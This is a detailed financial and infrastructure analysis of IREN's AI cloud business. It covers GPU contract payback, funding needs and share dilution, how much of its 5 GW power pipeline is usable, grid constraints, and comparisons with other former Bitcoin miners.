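In August, IREN said that recent three-year contracts, priced at more than $20 million per IT megawatt a year, would pay back their cost in about two years. It calculates the payback period by dividing the cost of "GPUs and ancillaries" by contracted revenue minus direct costs. The calculation leaves out the building, interest, head office costs and tax.

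The calculation below adds the building and interest for one IT megawatt. The assumptions for a recent three-year contract are:

- Rent of $20 million a year.
- Running costs of 14% of revenue, based on the 86% margin IREN reported for AI cloud in the September quarter. This leaves $17.2 million a year.
- GPUs and ancillaries at $34.4 million, the cost at which IREN's formula gives exactly two years.
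- A building at $15 million, an assumed price for a new liquid-cooled hall with its power and cooling equipment.
- Interest of 9% on whatever part of the total cost has not yet been recovered.

For Microsoft, the assumptions are rent of $9.7 million, running costs of 15%, GPUs at $29 million, the same building and 6% interest.

| Costs included | Recent three-year contract | Microsoft contract |
|---|---|---|
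| GPUs and ancillaries (IREN's method) | 2.0 years | 3.5 years |
| GPUs and building | 2.9 years | 5.3 years |
| GPUs, building and interest | 3.5 years | 6.6 years |

IREN's claim is plausible by its own definition, but recovering the full cost takes longer than the three-year contract. Payback is faster where IREN already has a building. Most of its recent signings are for air-cooled capacity at Childress, and if refitting an old hall there cost $5 million per megawatt, the payback period, including interest, would be 2.7 years. The figure for Microsoft is slightly too high because its prepayment carries no interest.

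A payback period also doesn't account for what happens afterwards. A building can serve several generations of GPUs, and IREN designs its data centers to last more than 20 years. The next table shows the yearly rent per IT megawatt at which IREN would break even if the building's cost were spread over 20 years and the GPUs' cost over three to six, with interest at the same rates.

| Years the GPUs earn that rent | Recent contract (rent: $20m) | Microsoft contract (rent: $9.7m) |
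|---|---|---|
| 3 | $17.7m | $14.3m |
| 4 | $14.3m | $11.4m |
| 5 | $12.2m | $9.6m |
| 6 | $10.8m | $8.5m |

On these assumptions, IREN would make money on a recent contract even if the GPUs were worthless when it ended. The Microsoft contract roughly breaks even over its five years, so IREN's profit depends on what the GPUs earn after that.

Head office costs make both results worse. IREN spent $224 million on administration and research in the September quarter. Spreading this over the 800 MW it wants to have by the end of 2027 would add about $1.3 million to every figure in the table. The three-year contract would still make a small profit, but Microsoft's GPUs would take about six years to break even.

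Microsoft's strong credit lowers IREN's borrowing costs, but the savings make up for little of the low price Microsoft pays. Borrowing $3.6 billion at 6% instead of 9% saves $108 million a year, or about $0.5 million per megawatt, while the newest five-year contracts bring in $12 million more per megawatt than Microsoft's. IREN plans to borrow against the buildings next, and Microsoft's contract may still help it do so.

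### The $6 billion still to find

On 5 November 2026, IREN said it had about $15 billion of capital spending left in the financial year to June 2027. It had funding for about $9 billion and was still looking for $6 billion.

The $9 billion matches the total of IREN's cash and undrawn loans. At the end of September it had $5.8 billion in cash, but about $2.3 billion of that was restricted, mainly for GPU purchases, leaving about $3.5 billion unrestricted. If the plan uses all of this money, IREN will have to pay interest and staff out of its revenue, or raise more than $6 billion.

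At the end of June, IREN had about $7.6 billion each in cash and debt. By the end of September, debt had risen to $10.2 billion and cash had fallen by $1.8 billion, leaving net debt of $4.4 billion. The company lost $263 million that quarter. Its adjusted earnings were $66 million, but they exclude depreciation, interest and share-based pay.

IREN has already cut its spending plans. In August it forecast capital spending of up to $30 billion for the year, according to 金融界, but the new figures add up to about $20 billion. Daniel Roberts, the co-chief executive, told Greg Lewis, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG, that the state of financial markets was the only reason for the cut. He said IREN would not pursue growth at any cost.

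A Goldman Sachs analyst asked why the target of 0.8 GW (IT) by the end of 2027 had not changed. Roberts replied that the cut reflected slower spending on more than 35 GW of early-stage projects outside the 5 GW pipeline. That may not explain all $10 billion. He also said IREN was deliberately holding off on buying all of next year's GPUs, which could move some of the cost past June. At the costs assumed above, the 0.5 GW planned for 2027 would require about $25 billion for GPUs and buildings, so IREN will probably need much more money after this financial year.

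Managers listed $12 billion to $15 billion of possible funding that would not involve selling shares or convertible notes. They want to borrow first against the four Microsoft halls, then against the air-cooled GPUs at Childress, with the contracts with Nvidia and a frontier AI lab supporting the GPU loans. IREN had $6 billion of data centers free of any lender's claim in September and expected to have $10 billion by June. These give it room to borrow, but pledging them would leave it less to fall back on if a project failed.

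IREN does not appear to have announced new funding for the gap since then. According to EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026), the $6 billion is for expansion beyond the $4 billion ARR target, which is already funded, subject to conditions in IREN's filing.

### What the backlog is worth

IREN's backlog, the revenue still to come under signed contracts, also supports new loans. It reached $20.3 billion at the end of September, up 22% in three months, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). Microsoft accounted for $9.6 billion, Nvidia for $3.4 billion, and AI developers, labs and resellers for $7.2 billion, 金融界 reports.

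About two-thirds of the backlog comes from two companies that can easily pay. Many of the other customers depend on investors to fund their losses, and an AI downturn could stop them paying just as GPU rents fall. IREN asks weaker customers for larger prepayments to reduce this risk. But it has already received and spent some of that money, so the cash still to come is less than the backlog.

IREN's newest five-year contract includes a prepayment of about 90% of the GPU cost. Cape Fear Advisors warns against comparing this with Microsoft's 20%, which is a share of the contract's value. Microsoft's prepayment is 33% of the GPU cost. Assuming GPUs cost $34.4 million per megawatt, the new prepayment would be about 28% of the contract's value. The larger prepayment is still a clear improvement for IREN, which would need to borrow little for those GPUs. Cape Fear Advisors also notes that IREN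 has publicly filed only the Microsoft contract, so outsiders can't check the terms of the new one.

### Convertible notes, new shares and a falling price

Most of IREN's debt is in convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. Investors accept low interest because they can profit if the shares rise. In fiscal 2026, IREN raised $6.3 billion from these notes and $4.7 billion by selling shares. It used $1.6 billion to persuade holders of older notes to convert early, and spent $449 million on capped calls, options that offset some of the dilution if the share price rises above the conversion price.

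Existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. The September quarter's loss of 66 cents a share implies an average of about 400 million shares, up from 283.5 million at the end of October 2025. Someone who owned 1% then and bought no more shares would own about 0.7%.

IREN's shares closed at $67.83 on 6 November 2025, according to *IREN Reports Record FY26 Q1 Profitability* (South, 2025). On 5 November 2026 they closed at $18.03, down 73%, before recovering to $21.64 the next day. The delay at Childress explains only part of the fall. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that IREN fell 47.1% between 30 September and 6 November, while the rival neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell 46.7% and 45.1%. The Nasdaq Composite fell 8.5%.

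At $21.64 a share, IREN would have to issue about 277 million new shares to raise $6 billion, almost as many as existed a year earlier. At the 2025 price, it would have had to issue 88 million. The low price also means that few noteholders are likely to convert, so IREN may have to repay the notes in cash or refinance them, though most of its debt isn't due until 2032 or later.

### The analysts' disagreement

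Cantor Fitzgerald, whose analyst Brett Knoblauch covers IREN, kept its "Overweight" rating in November, meaning it expected the shares to do better than their peers. It cut its price target to $47, which was still more than twice the share price. Cantor wrote that, apart from the delay, the quarter "beat expectations on financial metrics". BTIG, Macquarie and H.C. Wainwright also lowered their targets, and Goldman Sachs stayed neutral.

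Supporters of the shares can point to rising rents, larger prepayments and buildings that IREN has not yet borrowed against. Roberts told analysts that the gap between strong demand and weak markets was unlikely to last. If it did, he said, IREN could still raise money from its 5 GW of sites, for example through infrastructure funds.

Luke Yang, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, praised IREN's progress in August, but by 15 October he was warning that it faced a tougher credit environment. Morningstar's *IREN Ltd Analysis* also lists a note by Yang and Javier Correonero on whether credit markets could finance a trillion-dollar AI buildout. Ehsan (2026), in *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips*, contrasted the large prepayment with IREN's shrinking cash, rising debt and unfunded $6 billion.

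Whether IREN can borrow probably matters more than the interest rate it pays. In the calculation above, raising the rate from 9% to 12% lifts the break-even rent on GPUs that last five years by only $1.2 million, to $13.4 million. IREN's recent contracts could cover that increase. But if lenders stopped financing neoclouds altogether, IREN would have to sell shares at a low price, find customers willing to prepay nearly everything, or build more slowly.

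A fall in GPU rents would do more damage than higher interest. If new contracts fell back to the $9.7 million Microsoft agreed to in 2025, GPUs bought at 2026 prices would lose money for every GPU lifetime in the table. Signed contracts protect IREN from lower rents for three to five years if customers keep paying, but they don't cover the GPUs it has yet to rent out.

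## How much of the 5 GW is usable, and what limits it

In November 2026, IREN had GPUs running on about 125 MW of the 5 GW it advertises, or 2.5%. It could draw another 785 MW at the Canadian sites and Childress, where it is replacing Bitcoin miners and building new halls. Sweetwater 1 has an energized 1,400 MW substation but no finished data center. The remaining 2,690 MW, more than half of the total, has no energized connection yet.

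### How the total reached 5 GW

IREN's pipeline grew from about 3 GW to 5 GW in six months. Every figure below is gross.

| Date | Sites added | Running total | IREN's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | British Columbia 160 MW, Childress 750 MW, Sweetwater 2,000 MW | 2,910 MW | About 3 GW |
| February 2026 | Kiowa 1,600 MW | 4,510 MW | More than 4.5 GW |
| May 2026 | Spain 490 MW | 5,000 MW | 5 GW |
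| June 2026 | Bundey 800 MW | 5,800 MW | More than 5 GW |

In November 2025, Converge Digest's *IREN Accelerates Build-out of 3 GW AI Cloud Platform* (2025) used the first of these totals to describe the business. One new site and one acquisition then raised the total by 72% but added no power that IREN could use at the time.

IREN has continued to describe its pipeline as "more than 5 GW" since signing the Bundey agreement, so the figure may now be too low. According to 金融界, IREN also put Mackenzie at 100 MW on the November results call, up from 80 MW. 金融界 also reports 1.54 GW for Sweetwater 1, probably in error, because it still reports 2 GW for the whole campus.

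IREN also has more than 35 GW of projects at earlier stages. None has a grid connection agreement, and 金融界 describes them as speculative. Redbank, the 900 MW Australian proposal, probably belongs in this group.

At full load all year, 5 GW would use 43.8 TWh (5 GW × 8,760 hours), about as much electricity as New Zealand generates in a year. At an average load of 80%, it would use 35 TWh.

At IREN's usual ratio of 1.5 gross megawatts to one IT megawatt, about 3.3 GW of the 5 GW would be available for computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data center in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, had 946 MW of IT power. IREN's full pipeline would have about 3.5 times as much, but at the end of September IREN had 93 MW of IT power running, about a tenth of Colossus 2's.

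More efficient cooling would raise the 3.3 GW available for computing. Horizon 1 accounts for 50 of the 93 MW, and most of the other 43 MW is probably at Prince George, which has a 50 MW grid connection. That would mean Prince George needs about 1.2 MW of grid capacity for each megawatt of computing, helped by a cool climate. If every site could match that ratio, 5 GW would support almost 4.2 GW of computing. The extra 0.8 GW would equal IREN's target for the end of 2027. Anthony Lewis, the chief financial officer, said on the November call that Nvidia was studying higher operating temperatures, which would leave more of a site's power for the computers.

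### What each site has reached

The next table shows how many gross megawatts at each site have reached each step, assuming a 50 MW (IT) Horizon hall needs 75 MW from the grid. It excludes mining halls that IREN has not yet converted.

| Site | Agreement claimed | Grid study passed | Substation energized | AI halls finished | GPUs running | Customer paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 160 | 160 | 160 | At least 50 | 50 | 50 |
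| Childress | 750 | 750 | 750 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Sweetwater | 2,000 | 2,000, conditionally | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kiowa | 1,600 | Not public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 490 | 490, probably | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **3,400** | **2,310** | **200** | **125** | **125** |
| **Share of 5 GW** | **100%** | **68%** | **46%** | **4%** | **2.5%** | **2.5%** |
| Bundey (extra) | 800 | Not public | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

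Some of these entries are judgment calls. Sweetwater's 2,000 MW has a favorable position in ERCOT's study, but the results aren't due until April 2027. Spain's 490 MW counts as studied because Red Eléctrica checks whether the grid can supply a project before granting an access permit. The Galician site reportedly has 8.5 MW running, which would add very little to the Spanish row.

The halls column for Childress includes Horizon 1 and 2. In early November, all of Horizon 3's data rooms had power and its GPUs were on site, so the total could soon reach 275 MW. The customer column is based on the assumption that Microsoft is paying for Horizon 1, as IREN's revenue suggests.

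The biggest drop comes after a substation has power. Substations with power serve 46% of the pipeline, but only 4% has a finished AI hall. Most of the difference is at Sweetwater 1 and in the parts of Childress that IREN built for mining.

The 46% also overstates how much power IREN can use, because Sweetwater 1's load commissioning plan may allow much less than 1,400 MW at first. A stricter count includes only British Columbia and Childress, which together have 910 MW, or 18% of the 5 GW. IREN had 810 MW of that in operation by August 2025, nearly all for mining, so the grid can almost certainly deliver it.

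### Did the targets change, or only the unit?

In May 2026, IREN aimed to reach 0.48 GW in 2026 and 1.21 GW in 2027. In August, it gave the targets as 0.3 GW and 0.8 GW of IT capacity. The August figures are about a third lower, but the plan seems to be the same.

The May figures were gross. In November 2025, IREN's plan for 2026 used 16% of its 3 GW of secured power, according to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, which works out to 480 MW. For 2027, Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists both 800 MW of IT load and 1.2 GW of gross capacity.

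The parts fit too:

- British Columbia's 160 MW and about 300 MW for the four Microsoft halls make 460 MW. IREN also planned about 74,000 GPUs for British Columbia and the air-cooled halls at Childress, 11,000 more than it had announced for British Columbia alone. Those would need another 20 to 30 MW.
- For 2027, BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* reports 730 MW under construction. Adding that to 480 MW gives 1,210 MW.
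- Sweetwater 1 should supply 300 MW of the 730 MW. That leaves 430 MW, probably at Childress, where IREN plans two more liquid-cooled halls, Horizon 5 and 6, and more air-cooled capacity. If the new halls are the same size as the first four, about 280 MW would be air-cooled, including Nvidia's 60 MW.

The change of unit makes the figures more useful to customers, who pay for computing rather than cooling. But rounding to a tenth of a gigawatt makes the 2026 target easier to meet. The 480 MW plan would have provided 320 to 350 MW (IT), while as little as 250 MW would round to 0.3 GW.

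IREN will probably miss even the rounded target by the end of the year. It had 93 MW (IT) in September, and the next three Microsoft halls, totaling 150 MW, have been delayed to January or February. If IREN finished Mackenzie, Canal Flats and the small air-cooled batch at Childress in time, it would have about 200 MW (IT).

The 2027 target depends on equipment as well as buildings. IREN needs to add 0.5 GW that year. 金融界 reports that it has ordered GPUs for 0.3 GW of this and has deliberately held off on buying the rest.

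### How long the rest could take

After building 1,210 MW, IREN would still have 3,790 MW of the 5 GW left to build. If it kept adding 730 MW a year, the pace it plans for 2027, it would finish in early 2033. At 480 MW a year, the amount it originally planned to reach by the end of 2026, it would finish in late 2035. Building Bundey as well would take another year or two.

Many of the grid connections have similar dates. Kiowa's full power may come well after 2028, and the last published dates for Badajoz and Bundey are 2031 and 2033. Even with unlimited money, IREN probably couldn't use the full 5 GW before the early 2030s.

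For the next few years, though, IREN may have more grid capacity than it can build data centers to use. Sweetwater 1 would have 1,100 MW left after its first phase, enough for a year and a half of construction at 730 MW a year. If ERCOT lets IREN increase its consumption that quickly, the company won't need power from Sweetwater 2, Kiowa, Spain or Bundey until the middle of 2029.

A shortage of money could be the first thing to slow construction. The recent contracts discussed earlier cost about $49 million per IT megawatt for the computers and the building. At that rate, the last 3,790 MW would cost about $125 billion, or about $25 billion a year over five years, which is more than the roughly $20 billion IREN plans to spend in the current financial year.

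IREN limits how much it spends on power it can't use yet. On the November call, co-chief executive Daniel Roberts described a "cheap option" approach, in which the company spends little to hold land and grid projects at first, then commits large sums as they get closer to the date when they can host computers. IREN can therefore afford a large pipeline, but adding a gigawatt to it is weak evidence that the company has the money to build on it.

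Local opposition could block or delay sites. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked on the call whether customers could leave or recover their prepayments if community objections delayed a project. According to 金融界, Roberts called the concerns completely reasonable and talked about local hiring and closed-loop cooling, but its account includes no answer about refunds. Kent Draper, the chief commercial officer, said IREN gets permits for Sweetwater as construction progresses. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's proposed halt on new permits could therefore affect even the 300 MW already under construction.

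### What older connections offer that new ones don't

IREN obtained its grid connections in Canada and Childress before most AI companies wanted large amounts of power there. It didn't have to compete in an auction, go through a joint study, or show that it had a long-term customer. It also kept the connections when it changed its business, so it could run GPUs on power it had first requested for mining.

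Another advantage of the Childress connection is that it predates 2026, so it should be exempt from the Senate Bill 6 blackout rule that probably applies to Sweetwater. An AI customer would pay more for its greater reliability, but IREN can't get another connection like it. Newer and stricter rules apply to most of the other 82% of the pipeline.

IREN has faced a shortage of grid capacity in three places, and each rations capacity differently. British Columbia makes developers compete for a fixed amount, Texas gives priority to the projects that are furthest along, and Spain mostly serves applicants in the order they applied.

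British Columbia's limit favors companies already connected to the grid. In Texas, a developer can improve its position by spending money early, as IREN did when it built the Sweetwater 1 substation. In Spain, applying early matters more, and a latecomer can buy a company that has already applied.

Australia is moving toward requiring power users to bring additional supply, such as new renewable power and firm supply. That would favor companies that can pay for power plants as well as data centers. It would also relieve the shortage more than a queue does, because a queue only allocates existing capacity.

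### Is power the scarcest input for AI?

The wait for a grid connection in Texas suggests that power is scarce. Many of the projects in the queue will never go ahead, but the real ones still have to wait for studies and new lines, and Roberts says a newcomer would wait into the 2030s. 信報財經新聞 reported that Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's British site for lack of power.

Building a new hall takes much less time than getting a grid connection. IREN built Horizon 1 and got its GPUs working in about 14 months, and even the last Microsoft hall should take about 20 months. For a company that has neither a site nor a building, the grid connection will usually determine when the data center can open.

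Rising contract prices are weaker evidence for the claim. They show a shortage of working GPUs, which can come from a lack of power, buildings, chips or money. Roberts expected Nvidia's next GPUs, Vera Rubin, to be extremely scarce in 2027.

Contract prices also suggest that customers expect the shortage to ease. A short contract now costs more than $40 million per megawatt a year. A customer who would pay $40 million for the first year of a five-year contract at $22 million a year is paying an average of only $17.5 million for each of the other four. If customers expected no new power until the 2030s, those later years should cost more. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPUs lose value as they age and landlords generally accept less for a long commitment.

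IREN's purchase in Spain tests the value of grid access more directly. IREN paid at most about $0.4 million per secured megawatt. The latest five-year contracts pay almost $10 million a year more per IT megawatt than the break-even rent calculated earlier, or about $6.5 million per gross megawatt. At that rate, the surplus from a megawatt in Spain could cover the price of its grid access in less than a month.

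If grid access were the only thing in short supply, Nostrum's owners should have been able to ask for much more. They may have sold too cheaply, since rents rose sharply after May. The sites also can't host GPUs before 2028, when rents may be lower. Another explanation that fits the low price is that many developers hold grid permits but few can raise the almost $50 million per megawatt needed to use them.

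Childress is the clearest evidence against power being the main bottleneck. The campus had enough electricity for all four halls before IREN started them, but three will still be late because of cabling, suppliers and testing. Other neoclouds have had similar trouble. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Business Insider used satellite images to investigate why Microsoft's outside capacity was late, and attributes the shortfall to construction delays at Microsoft's neocloud partners.

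Sweetwater also suggests that building data halls is a tighter limit than getting power, because its first substation will have been energized for about a year and a half before the first halls are ready. What IREN describes as scarce varies with the occasion. It promotes its 5 GW as the asset that is hard to copy, but in May, Roberts said "the bottleneck is delivered data center and GPU capacity".

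Financing has also become a limit. 信報財經新聞, citing The Information, reported that IREN was under pressure from higher borrowing costs. Roberts said the cut in spending plans mainly slowed work on the 35 GW of early projects. IREN is delaying its search for more power because it is short of money, so power is probably not its most urgent need.

Power is probably the slowest input to obtain, and it is already the main limit for competitors without a site. IREN's older grid connections got it past the longest wait, so in 2026 and 2027 it is limited by construction, chip supply and borrowing instead. Power could become its main limit again around 2029, when Sweetwater 1 fills up.

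### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid much of the wait for grid power by building its own power plant. xAI started its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024 partly on portable gas turbines, because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. The data center opened within months, but residents and environmental groups objected to the air pollution. Developers also have to wait for large turbines, because manufacturers have a backlog of orders.

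Wind and solar farms avoid the wait for gas turbines but need far more capacity. Williamson (2026), in *Plans unveiled for gigawatt-scale data centre*, reports that Gingerah Energy wants to build a 1 GW data center in the Kimberley, a remote region of Western Australia, with more than 6.7 GW of wind and solar and with gas and batteries as backup. If the wind and solar farms averaged 30% of their maximum output, they would generate about 2 GW, twice what the data center could use. The excess would reduce the hours it has to run on gas or batteries.

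Solar costs roughly A$1.7 million per megawatt and wind A$3.3 million, so 6.7 GW would cost A$11 billion to A$22 billion (about US$7 billion to US$14 billion). Equipping 1 GW with Nvidia GPUs at the price IREN is paying would cost about US$27 billion, so on-site power would add a quarter to a half to the cost of the computers, not counting batteries, gas plants and buildings. IREN's route is much cheaper where a grid connection is available. Gingerah is still seeking approval, so its project is evidence that developers are willing to consider on-site power, but not yet that it works.

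### Using less power at peak times

A site can also connect sooner by accepting occasional cuts to its power supply. Grids need enough power plants and lines to meet demand in a few extreme hours, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%.

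That is the same energy as shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, although the cuts would usually be partial and spread over more hours. At a yearly rent of $22 million per IT megawatt, a data center would lose about $55,000 per megawatt each year, far less than it would earn by opening even a month earlier. The estimate covers power plants but not bottlenecks on the lines to a particular site. A developer who needs a new transmission line might have to accept longer cuts or wait anyway.

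IREN's years of mining gave it more experience than most AI companies in cutting power use when demand on the grid is high, but its AI customers expect steady service. A customer could agree to pause training jobs at those times in return for a lower price or an earlier start. Google signed agreements with two US utilities in 2025 to reduce its machine-learning load when demand is high, so some AI companies will accept such cuts.

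Flexible power use could matter most at Sweetwater and Kiowa, where IREN may have to wait for new transmission lines or power plants. IREN hasn't said how much of the planned capacity at either site customers would let it interrupt.

### Other former miners

Several other Bitcoin miners also had large grid connections when AI companies began looking for power. Core Scientific, TeraWulf and Cipher mostly chose to become landlords. They provide the building, power and cooling, and the tenant buys the GPUs. The table uses one large contract for each company, signed or expanded by the end of 2025, and the share price falls that Cape Fear Advisors calculated from 30 September to 6 November 2026.

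| Company | Customer | Contract | Revenue per MW-year | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack | $3.7bn, 10 years, about 200 MW | $1.9m | −23.2% |
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | $10.2bn, 12 years, about 590 MW | $1.4m | −26.4% |
| Cipher | Amazon | $5.5bn, about 15 years, 300 MW | $1.2m | −58.6% |
| IREN | Microsoft | $9.7bn, 5 years, 200 MW | $9.7m | −47.1% |

IREN's revenue per megawatt is several times what Core Scientific earns in rent, but IREN also has to pay for the GPUs. If running costs are 15% of revenue and equipment costs $29 million per megawatt, repaid over five years at 6% interest, the Microsoft contract leaves about $1.4 million per megawatt a year for the building, the same as Core Scientific's rent. At 2025 prices, IREN was therefore taking on the cost and risk of owning GPUs for roughly a landlord's income, plus whatever the GPUs earn after five years.

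The newest contracts look much better. At $22 million a year, with the higher equipment cost and 9% interest used earlier, about $10 million per megawatt would be left for the building. A landlord with a fixed rent gets none of that increase until its lease ends. But it needs far less money to use each megawatt, so it can more easily fill a large site when lenders are cautious.

Investors have not consistently preferred the landlords. Shares in TeraWulf and Core Scientific fell about half as much as IREN's in the autumn, but Cipher's fell more. On 10 November, when analysts cut their price targets for IREN, its shares fell 10%, Cipher's 6% and TeraWulf's 2%, according to Moadel. Share prices over a few weeks also reflect each company's debts and news, not just its business model.

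Landlords face the same construction problems. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because a developer was late with a data center, which press reports identified as Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. Like IREN at Childress, Core Scientific finished late even though it had a former mining site with power and a tenant waiting.
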